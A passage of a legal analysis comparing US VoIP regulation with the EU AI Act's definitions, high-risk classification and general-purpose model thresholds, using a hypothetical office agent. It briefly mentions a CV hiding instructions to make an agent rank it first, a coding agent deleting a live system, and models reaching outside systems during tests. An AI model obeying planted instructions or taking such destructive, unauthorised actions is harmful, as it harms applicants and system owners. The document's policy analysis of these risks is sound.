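Companies could also exploit the rules by using internet technology where customers would never notice it. AT&T carried some long-distance calls between ordinary telephones over internet protocol for the middle part of the route, and argued that it owed no access charges on them. The FCC ruled against AT&T in April 2004. Converge Digest quotes the agency's concern that carriers would convert calls "merely to take advantage of the cost advantage".

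If the office agent phones suppliers through a line that only makes calls, the company providing the line has the emergency and caller ID duties but probably not the other duties. The agent's seller could have the same duties if it resells the line under its own name. Neither result depends on whether a person or an AI model is talking.

### SkypeOut and Gmail

The EU's 2002 telecommunications rules used one main category, the "electronic communications service", defined as a service, normally paid for, that consisted "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on electronic networks. In two judgments eight days apart in June 2019, the EU's Court of Justice found that one internet service met this definition and another did not.

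Belgium's regulator had fined Skype for not registering SkypeOut. Skype replied that it only supplied software and that other companies carried the signals. The Court held in *Skype Communications v IBPT* that SkypeOut was an electronic communications service. Users paid for the calls, and Skype had contracts with telephone companies to carry and complete them. These arrangements made Skype responsible to its users for carrying the signals, even though its terms of service disclaimed that responsibility.

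Germany's regulator had told Google to register Gmail, but the Court decided in *Google v Germany* that Gmail was not an electronic communications service. Google helps move email by splitting messages into packets and putting them onto the internet. The Court decided this was not enough, because internet access providers and network operators did most of the conveying and Google had not taken responsibility for their part.

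Both companies relied on other people's networks to let one person reach another. The Court treated them differently because Skype arranged and paid for the last stretch of each SkypeOut call, while Google sent its messages over the open internet. By the same reasoning, the Court would probably have treated a free call between two Skype users like Gmail, although it would sound the same as a SkypeOut call. The FCC had drawn roughly the same distinction between Vonage and pulver.com, based mostly on whether the service connected to the telephone network.

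This boundary makes sense for a duty to connect emergency calls but much less for confidentiality, because people want their email kept private no matter who carries it.

### A new category with graduated duties

By the time of these judgments, the EU had already decided to replace the test. The European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in December 2018, applied from December 2020. It kept the conveyance of signals as the test for some services, such as those that connect machines, and added a category for "interpersonal communications services". These services let a limited number of people exchange information directly and interactively, and the people taking part choose who receives it. A service can fall into this category even if its provider carries no signals. The Code also treats a service as paid for if users provide personal data in exchange.

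The category excludes communication that is only a minor feature of another service, such as chat in an online game. The Code divides the remaining services into number-based ones, which connect to ordinary telephone numbers, and number-independent ones, which do not. SkypeOut is number-based. Gmail and WhatsApp are number-independent, since WhatsApp uses a phone number only to identify the account.

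| Duty | Number-based | Number-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Register with a regulator | Countries may require it | No |
| Connect emergency calls | Yes, if users can call ordinary numbers | No |
| Let customers keep their numbers | Yes | No |
| Keep the service secure | Yes | Yes |
| Work with competing services | Regulators may require it | Only in exceptional cases |

For number-independent services, the exceptional cases arise when a widely used service threatens people's ability to reach each other, and the European Commission must act before a national regulator can. Security duties now come from a separate cybersecurity law.

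The new category also affected the EU's rules on confidential communications, which use the Code's definitions. In December 2020 those rules began to cover webmail and messaging. Some companies were scanning messages for images of child abuse, which could now be unlawful, so the EU passed a temporary exemption in July 2021.

An AI agent fits the category awkwardly. The Code's introductory text excludes exchanges between machines but includes a company's communications if a natural person is involved on at least one side. If the office agent emails a supplier's employee, the email service is carrying an interpersonal communication. If the agent negotiates with the supplier's own agent and nobody reads the messages, the email service may not be carrying one. In either case, the office agent is probably not an interpersonal communications service, because it takes part in the conversation instead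 of connecting two other people.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act to replace the Code. The Act would apply directly, whereas the Code is a directive that each country writes into its own law. A company could register in one country and operate across the EU. Network operators and other internet companies could use a voluntary procedure to settle disputes about how they work together. The proposal would largely keep the division between number-based and number-independent services, so it would change who supervises a service more than it would change its duties.

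### The two routes compared

The EU's approach covers more services. The Code included messaging, email and one-way calling from the start, while the FCC's definition left out one-way calling and was never meant to cover messaging. The two approaches differ less in how well their duties fit the technology. The Registered Location rule fits well because the FCC wrote it for internet telephony, and the Code achieves a similar fit by requiring emergency calling only from services that let users dial ordinary numbers.

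Stability is harder to judge in the American case. The main duties survived in court and through four changes of president, while broadband's classification changed back and forth. Companies knew they had to connect 911 calls even though they did not know how the law classified them. The uncertainty shifted to state regulation and the right to connect with other companies' networks.

The legal basis for these duties may also be weakening. In June 2024, 74.5 percent of American residential landline-type connections used internet protocol, according to the FCC's *Advancing IP Interconnection* (2025). Public Knowledge argues that ancillary jurisdiction over VoIP depends on a regulated telephone network and will disappear when companies retire the old one. This argument is convincing for duties with little other legal support, such as notice before a shutdown. It is weaker for emergency calls,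 accessibility and caller ID, which now have their own statutes. The FCC would also keep its control of telephone numbers, which it used in December 2025 to tighten the rules for VoIP providers that obtain numbers directly. *Federal Communications Commission Tightens Direct Number Access Rules for VoIP Providers* (Frappier, Garvin and Miles, 2026) describes the change as a measure against robocalls, fraud and national security risks.

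The FCC can add or remove a single duty fairly quickly. In March 2026 it gave carriers blanket permission to stop offering VoIP over copper wires to new customers. The EU, by contrast, took more than four years from proposing the Code to applying it, and has now begun the process again. But the FCC needs a legal basis for each duty it adds, and since *Comcast* a general policy is not enough.

In October 2025, the FCC asked whether it should finally classify interconnected VoIP as a telecommunications service and, if so, whether it should use forbearance to lift every common carrier duty that VoIP companies don't already have. Customers might notice almost no difference, but NCLC (2026), a consumer law centre, warns that the new classification could undermine efforts to hold VoIP companies accountable for illegal calls. The warning is plausible partly because the main statute of the Federal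 Trade Commission (FTC) exempts common carriers, so a change meant to settle the FCC's powers could reduce the FTC's.

Legislators could regulate AI agents the way the United States regulated VoIP, with one duty for agents that make payments and another for agents that rank job applicants. The FCC was able to start regulating VoIP because it already had authority over communication by wire and controlled the telephone numbers that VoIP companies needed. But no American agency has comparable authority over everything the office agent does, so each duty would need either a new statute or a regulator that already covers that task.

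## "AI system" and intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The FCC regulated internet telephony by adding one duty at a time. The EU's AI Act instead defines a single category, the "AI system", that covers almost all modern AI, and assigns most of its duties according to each system's intended purpose. Most AI agents clearly belong in the category, but their intended purpose is much harder to determine because sellers often market the same agent for almost any office task.

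### The definition, element by element

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system in one long sentence. The office agent meets each part of it.

| Element | The office agent |
|---|---|
| A machine-based system | It is software running on computers |
| Designed for "varying levels of autonomy" | It chooses its own steps, and the customer approves only some of them |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It remembers earlier conversations and documents |
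| Has explicit or implicit objectives | The customer asks for printer paper and expects a reasonable price |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Its model reads emails and web pages and works out what to do next |
| Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | It sends emails and places orders, and the paper arrives |

The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so an agent that never learns from its users still qualifies. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that agents satisfy every element. They think the last element captures the main difference between an agent and a model that only writes text, which is the agent's ability to use tools to change things elsewhere.

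Inference is the element most likely to exclude software from the definition of an AI system. Suppose a company's stock program orders ten packs of paper whenever fewer than three remain, under a rule an employee wrote. The program acts without supervision, but it probably isn't an AI system, because it infers nothing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) likewise point out that some software and some automated decision-making fall outside the Act.

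The definition does not specify how a system must make its inferences, so it avoids the weakness of the American autodialer definition. The seller of the office agent could replace the model, the harness and every tool, and the product would still be an "AI system" under the Act. The definition covers highly capable agents even though, as Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, they appeared only after the Act was drafted.

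### What the Commission has said about agents

The European Commission writes in its official guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface as well. The Commission says it cannot be more precise because people use the term "AI agent" for different kinds of software.

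It also calls its views "only preliminary", because agents are developing quickly. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, is monitoring agents and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

Being an AI system does not by itself bring many duties. The Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which apply to every AI system. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. When the office agent phones a supplier in week three, its seller must therefore have designed it to disclose that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty is the same for a mobile phone and a business landline, unlike the consent rules in American robocall law.

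### How a system becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to a "high-risk AI system". Under Article 6, a system is high-risk in two cases. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some machinery and medical devices. The second, which matters more for office software, is AI whose purpose is listed in Annex III.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, it covers only the specific uses listed. For example, it lists judging whether a person is creditworthy, but not whether a company is.

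Whether an AI system falls under a listed high-risk use depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". Evidence of that purpose includes the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents. The provider classifies the system before putting it on the market, but national authorities can disagree and impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid its duties. A listed use remains listed even if a human reviewer is added.

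This trigger lets a seller find out its duties before launch and lets an authority check documents without monitoring every customer. The obvious weakness is that the seller writes most of those documents.

The list is also easier to update than most of the categories in telecommunications law. The Commission must review it every year and can add new uses without a new statute, but only within the eight existing areas. Ordinary purchasing is not one of them, so a rule for every agent that spends money would require an amendment to the Act.

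### Buying paper, then ranking applicants

Annex III does not cover the office agent's purchase of printer paper in week one, and would not cover it even if the agent compared bids from several suppliers. The European Commission explains in the draft guidelines that a system for evaluating bids is not high-risk merely because one bidder might be self-employed, as long as the system assesses the bid and not the person.

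The difference between a high-risk use and one that is not high-risk can be small. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system is an online platform that ranks self-employed people for customers who need help with tasks, because the ranking affects who gets work. If the customer asks the agent to find a freelance bookkeeper rather than to find paper, the agent may be selecting a person for work and could fall under Annex III.

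In week two the agent ranks 200 job applicants. Annex III includes systems meant for recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The draft describes a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters its "top 5 candidates". The recruiters can override the tool, but the Commission still considers it high-risk because they rely mainly on its rankings and scores.

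Article 6(3) exempts some listed uses that have little influence on a decision. A system can qualify if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares material for someone else's assessment

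Ranking applicants fits none of these descriptions. The exemption also does not cover a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work. A seller that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

Other recruitment tasks can come out differently, judging by the draft's examples:

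| Task | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Check a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Exempt | The answer is a simple fact |
| Write a job description from a recruiter's list of skills | Exempt | A person chose the criteria |
| Choose the skills, then write the description | High-risk | The system sets the criteria |
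| Rank the applicants | High-risk | The ranking influences who advances |

An agent may do several of these tasks in a row. If its linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would assess them as a single system. The seller could not avoid the duties by using separate modules to sort CVs, score them and book interviews. This approach suits agents because a step that is harmless by itself can contribute to a harmful sequence.

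### Agents sold for every office task

All of this assumes the seller intended the agent for recruitment. Suppose the seller instead advertises it for any office task and never mentions hiring. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it had been unclear whether a provider could keep a product out of the high-risk class by how it described the product, or whether authorities could look at how people actually used it.

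The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, would largely settle this against the seller. If a provider presents a system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Terms of service that ban use in recruitment are not enough if the provider's advertising or examples encourage it. The limits have to be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials.

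The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that the standard may be hard to meet. Many providers of general-purpose AI advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

Classification can produce odd results because it attaches to the product and not to each task. The seller of an agent for any office task would owe the high-risk duties even if a particular customer used it only to buy paper. A purchasing agent whose seller had clearly excluded recruitment would not be high-risk, even though the same underlying model could rank job applicants if a customer asked. A customer who used the agent to rank applicants could take on the provider's duties. The seller would not have to make the agent refuse, because the draft requires sellers to describe limits on use but not to enforce them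 in the software.

The cheapest response for the twelve-person company may therefore be to rewrite its website's description of the agent. This protects applicants if the company also blocks recruitment tasks. Otherwise, customers will probably keep using the agent to rank applicants, and the company will have prepared it for that task less carefully than if it had accepted the high-risk label.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. A seller could argue that the Commission has gone too far, since the Act separately classifies foreseeable use outside the intended purpose as misuse. The Commission's best answer is that the definition of intended purpose includes uses stated in advertising, so a provider that advertises an agent for everything has specified every use as intended. That seems right for the office agent with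 the broad website. It is less convincing for an agent whose advertising is merely vague, if the Commission relies mainly on what the software can do.

The draft may still change. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

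### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

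One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers, so standards turn general duties into requirements an engineer can check. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in preparation.

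Under the original version of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2026 is also exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. This exception suits a finished product better than an agent, because a seller that adds a new tool to its agent every month would have to decide each time whether the addition was a significant change.

### Accuracy without a right answer

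Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the system's accuracy levels in the instructions, along with how it measured them. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans.

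Gardhouse and colleagues think accuracy works well as a requirement when engineers have a fixed test, such as labelled pictures for an image-recognition system, but badly for many tasks given to agents. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. Several allocations might be defensible, and none is clearly correct.

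Ranking job applicants raises the same difficulty. Suppose the seller compares the agent's top ten applicants with a recruiter's top ten, and eight names match. The seller could declare 80 percent accuracy, but this would measure only how closely the agent imitates that recruiter, including any bias. A second recruiter might agree with the first on just six names, and the test could not show which recruiter had chosen better.

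Parts of the task have right answers, so the seller can test whether the agent read each applicant's qualifications correctly and whether it overlooked anyone. Buying paper is similar, since many brands would do, but the paper has to be the right size and within the budget. For open-ended work, accuracy may have to mean meeting the requirements that all acceptable outcomes share. Testing for these would catch gross failures, such as the vending machine agent selling metal cubes below cost, but a ranking of applicants could pass every test and still be unfair.

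The Act does not define consistency. Engineers usually measure it by how much a system's accuracy or robustness varies over time, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it therefore inherits the weaknesses of those measures. This seems too pessimistic for rankings. If the seller runs the same 200 applications through the agent twice and one applicant falls from fifth place to sixtieth, the comparison reveals unreliable behaviour even though nobody knows that applicant's correct place. Repeated runs cannot show that a stable ranking is a good one, however, because an agent can be biased in the same way every time.

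Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts after launch in ways that its provider cannot trace. The office agent's behaviour could drift if its memory of earlier hiring decisions gradually changed how it ranked people. The seller would need to detect and explain that change.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, robustness suits agents best because it concerns whether a system behaves reliably as conditions change. But the Act deals mainly with technical faults and with biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. It deals less with agents that pursue their goals in unintended ways, or with failures that arise only when several systems interact. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, an example from the article, colluded to raise margins even though each could have passed a test for technical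 faults.

Article 9 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to manage risks continuously, including after launch. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it may miss harms the provider did not foresee.

On cybersecurity, Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act lists familiar attacks, such as corrupted training data and "adversarial examples", but not instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. An applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the agent to rank that CV first. But Article 15 describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which seems broad enough to include the CV. The general wording helps here, much as "electric signals" helped the British courts with the telephone.

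### Stopping an agent

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

This works reasonably well if the agent only produces a list, since the recruiter can ignore it. But careful oversight of the whole ranking would take ten hours, at three minutes for each of the 200 applications, so a busy recruiter may read only the top of the list. Applicants the agent wrongly ranked near the bottom would then be the least likely to get a second look.

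Oversight becomes harder once the agent acts on its own ranking. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that agents may place orders or complete transactions that nobody can undo, and that a stopped agent may have no "safe state" to return to. They cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. If the office agent begins emailing rejections to 190 applicants and the recruiter stops it after 60, the stop button prevents the remaining emails but can't undo the 60 already sent.

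In their view, Article 14 relies too heavily on human attention, and real control of agents requires technical measures such as automatic logs and alerts about unusual behaviour. Another option is to set permissions so that the agent can draft the rejections but cannot send them without approval. Article 14 leaves providers free to build all of this, so the lack of standards explaining what effective oversight of an agent involves may be a bigger obstacle than the article's text. But an agent that asks for approval of everything saves little work, and a person who approves 190 nearly identical emails may stop reading them.

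Some of the Act's other duties would do little for the applicants in week two. Some users of high-risk systems must assess effects on fundamental rights, but Gardhouse and Oueslati note that this duty does not cover private employment. The Act's data rules are written for a fixed set of data that a provider can check before launch, but the office agent takes in new emails and CVs every day.

### Should the Act name agents?

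A technology-neutral definition describes what a thing does without naming a particular technique or design. Nannini and colleagues defend the AI Act's use of such a definition and call the lack of a category for agents "a deliberate design choice". In their view, the legislators regulated AI systems in general so that they would not have to update the definition whenever engineers adopted a new design. Providers should therefore start by listing what the agent does, what data it uses, which systems it connects to and whom it affects, and spend less effort on deciding what kind of agent it is.

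Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents but think it fits them badly. They argue that it rests on three assumptions that hold less well for agents: a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company in the supply chain has a distinct role.

The two groups disagree more about how well the duties will work than about the definition. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards that deal with agents explicitly and AI Office guidance on the underlying models, rather than a category for agents. Nannini and colleagues also rely on standards, and expect the one on cybersecurity to address how providers should restrict an agent's access to tools. They acknowledge a less hopeful view, quoting a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from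 agents".

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the Act's definition of "AI system". They argue that a model becomes an agent when engineers run it in a loop with tools, and that autonomy is not a matter of degree. They also think "intended purpose" cannot work for agents, because the developer cannot foresee the steps an agent will take. They would prefer regulators to look at permissions, system instructions and the code that runs the loop.

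Their description of how agents work is accurate, but their argument about purpose is weaker. The seller of a recruitment agent can't predict which web pages it will open but knows it will evaluate applicants, and Annex III requires no more detail than that. The argument is stronger for an agent sold for any task, which is why the Commission's draft has to attribute purposes to the agent's provider.

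A separate legal category for agents would also have boundaries that left some products out. The definition that Osmond and Jego propose includes acting "with minimal human intervention" and working within "prescribed instructions and guardrails". In law, the first phrase would give sellers a reason to add a confirmation button and claim that their product was no longer an agent, much as one-way calling services fell outside the FCC's definition of interconnected VoIP. The second could exclude an agent with no guardrails, which is probably the kind a regulator would most want to cover.

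Hacker and Holweg suggest instead shifting oversight to the software that coordinates agents. This is practical because that software can block a payment or an email before it is sent, whereas a person with a stop button usually reacts afterwards. It would help less when the office agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, since the two companies may not share coordinating software. Regulators could also adopt much of this idea through the standards for Article 14, without changing what counts as an AI system.

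Coverage is therefore a fairly strong argument for a neutral definition. But a definition this broad gives providers little guidance on what to do, so the standards bodies have to provide most of it, and they are already late. This supports Bennett Moses's doubt that neutral wording can keep a statute current, and her view that institutions have to do so.

The Act's history is also a reason not to rely on neutrality alone. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk. During negotiations, the Council and the Parliament added a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which serve too many purposes to be described by a single intended use. An agent meant for every office task is hard to describe for the same reason. If courts reject the Commission's approach to broad marketing, legislators may have to consider another special category.

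## "General-purpose AI model" and systemic risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Council and the Parliament were still working on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal relied on intended purpose, which suits a general-purpose model badly because its developer often does not know what other companies will build with it. Under the proposal, most duties would have fallen on the company that turned the model into a recruitment tool or a medical device, even if that company knew little about how the developer had trained the model.

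Later in the negotiations, lawmakers added a separate set of rules for such models, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe. They kept the scheme for AI systems and created a second category, the "general-purpose AI model", instead of stretching "intended purpose". The new category depends on what a model can do. The mismatch between the technology and the Act's categories had appeared before the Act became law, which helped because changing a bill is much easier than amending a statute. The office agent involves both categories, since it is an AI system built on a general-purpose model.

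### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The article sets no threshold for training computation, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. Under the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

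The number of operations, called training compute, grows with both the size of the model and the amount of training data. Engineers commonly estimate it as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. For a model with one billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^23

A model a hundred times larger, trained on the same text, would reach 10^25, the Act's threshold for its stricter rules.

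The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, so it treats its threshold of 10^23 operations as only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold could be. The Commission had consulted on a lower figure but raised it because the models that figure was based on included several that academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. It can change the threshold again without a new statute, but its guidelines do not bind the courts.

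The basic duties are mostly about information. A provider must document the model, help companies that build on it understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation duties do not apply to most open-source models. These duties are useful to the twelve-person seller of the office agent, which needs to know the limits of a model it did not train.

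### The presumption at 10^25 operations

The Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

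A general-purpose AI model is classed as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this figure as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training begins. It can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute, for example by submitting test results. It cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards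 as a way of meeting the duties that come with the classification. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's argument.

Training compute doesn't reflect some ways of making a model more capable. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one, and the guidelines let a developer leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The count also stops at deployment, so it excludes any extra compute a model uses to work longer on a customer's task. Estimates can be off by 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

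The Act provides for some of this. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", and can add benchmarks. It does both through delegated acts, secondary laws that the Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission has a firmer basis for updating the thresholds than the FCC had when it tried to redefine "the public switched network", because the Act explicitly allows the change and gives the reason it might be needed.

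In the consolidated text of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations. It may be difficult to decide whether to raise or lower it. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers will exceed it with models that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Additional benchmarks could address both problems, although developers could run them only once they had a model to test.

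The underlying standard also changes. In the guidelines, the Commission says it does not expect "high-impact capabilities" to mean a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. An older model could therefore drop out of the class without becoming any less dangerous. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". The uncertainty matters more for a company with a borderline model than for the largest developers, whose newest models are clearly covered.

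### Designation for autonomy and tools

The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data and number of users. *Recital 111* adds "its level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to".

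Autonomy and tools turn a model into an agent, so this is the closest the Act comes to a rule about agents. The European Commission says these two factors "can be decisive" in a designation. For example, it could designate a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations because the model can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The duties would begin when the Commission told the provider of its decision, and the provider could ask for a reassessment six months later. Article 52(4) also lets the Commission update the designation criteria by delegated act.

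The criterion about tools is hard to apply because a model reaches tools only through the software around it, and each customer connects different ones. If the Commission counts only the tools that the model's own provider supplies, it will miss most of what other companies add. If it counts any tool that a customer could connect, nearly every modern language model will qualify, and the criterion will not help distinguish between them.

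### Fine-tuning a large model and adding tools

Suppose the twelve-person company builds its office agent on a model that another firm trained with just over 10^25 operations. The company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) with records of office work, which takes 10^22 operations. It then connects the model to email, a browser and a payment service.

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

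| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training | 10^25 |
| One third of the original training | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning by the company | 10^22 |
| Connecting the tools | 0 |
| Original training plus fine-tuning | 1.001 × 10^25 |

The fine-tuning adds 0.1 percent to the original compute and would have to be about 333 times larger to reach the threshold. Notifications to the Commission give compute to two significant figures, so the reported figure would be 1.0 × 10^25 both before and after the fine-tuning. Connecting the tools adds no compute to the total because it involves no training.

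The model could previously explain how to order printer paper, and now it can order the paper and pay for it. It may also do its tasks better, since the software around a model affects its performance, but changing that software would not affect the legal measure. The company becomes the provider of an AI system, while the firm that trained the model remains the model's provider.

The Commission has reasonable grounds for a high threshold, since thousands of companies fine-tune models and few could carry out the evaluations required for models with systemic risk. The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. A company that used 4 × 10^22 operations to modify a model trained with 10^23 would become its provider, but the same amount would be only 0.4 percent of the compute used to train the 10^25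 model.

The guidelines also state that the original provider cannot foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is doubtful. A little training that teaches a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could change its risk more than a lot of training on office documents.

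Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had made a significant difference. But a company that had relied on the published figure could fairly complain. Comparing the model's behaviour before and after the change would measure the difference directly, though small companies might struggle to run the tests, and someone would still have to decide how large a difference is significant. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its threshold and says that its approach may change.

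Who counts as having modified the model also depends on who controls it. If the company fine-tunes the model through the developer's online service and never holds the model's weights (its trained parameters), the Commission may regard the developer as the modifier.

### What the Code of Practice asks about agents

The Act makes the developers of the largest models responsible for considering how people will use them as agents. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

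The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it requires every provider to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Evaluations have to show what the model can do in practice, including when it is connected to tools and other software, so asking it single questions is not enough. The developer of the model inside the office agent might give the model a goal, a mailbox and a browser in a test environment, then watch whether it exceeds its instructions over a long series of actions. Under the Code, providers should also consider whether a model keeps learning after release and whether it might collude with other AI systems.

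The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the assessment and improvements in the model's abilities. If the risk is too high, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Possible safeguards include releasing the model in stages, limiting who can use it and controlling the agents built on it.

The objection is therefore wrong about the most capable models, at least on paper. It is stronger for agents that run on smaller models, because the providers of those models have none of these duties unless the Commission designates the model. Even a careful developer cannot test every combination of tools and permissions that its customers will choose. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some risks appear only after another company has built and deployed an agent.

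The Code also does little for the 200 job applicants. One employer's unfair ranking is not a systemic risk, so it falls mainly under the high-risk rules. The same bias might be a systemic risk if it came from the model and affected thousands of agents built on it, since the harm could then spread at scale.

### Models still in testing

In 2026 several developers disclosed that models had reached other organisations' real computer systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes such incidents at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These incidents are awkward for the Act because most product laws assume that a product becomes dangerous to outsiders only after the maker starts selling it.

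The Commission told Soares that the duties on an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Several parts of the Act support this. Its introductory text refers to managing risks across a model's "entire" lifecycle, and a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, which would achieve little if no duty applied until release.

The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) also excludes such models from the Act's scope. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU, for distribution or use, as part of a commercial activity. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation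 and says experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

The answer probably depends on the model's connection to the market. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model and count some internal uses as placing a model on the market.

| Model under test | Likely position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
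| The provider already sells it in the EU | The duties apply |
| New version from the same training run as a model on sale | The duties apply, because it is the same model |
| Unreleased, but essential to a service for customers | The duties apply, because the internal use counts as placing it on the market |
| Unreleased, from a new training run, and used only in tests | Disputed |

The last case is the hardest. The Commission could argue that the model's lifecycle has already begun because the developer plans to sell it. The developer could reply that it may abandon the model, which would then never have legally been a general-purpose AI model. Damaging another company's systems during a test is also hard to describe as supplying that company with a model.

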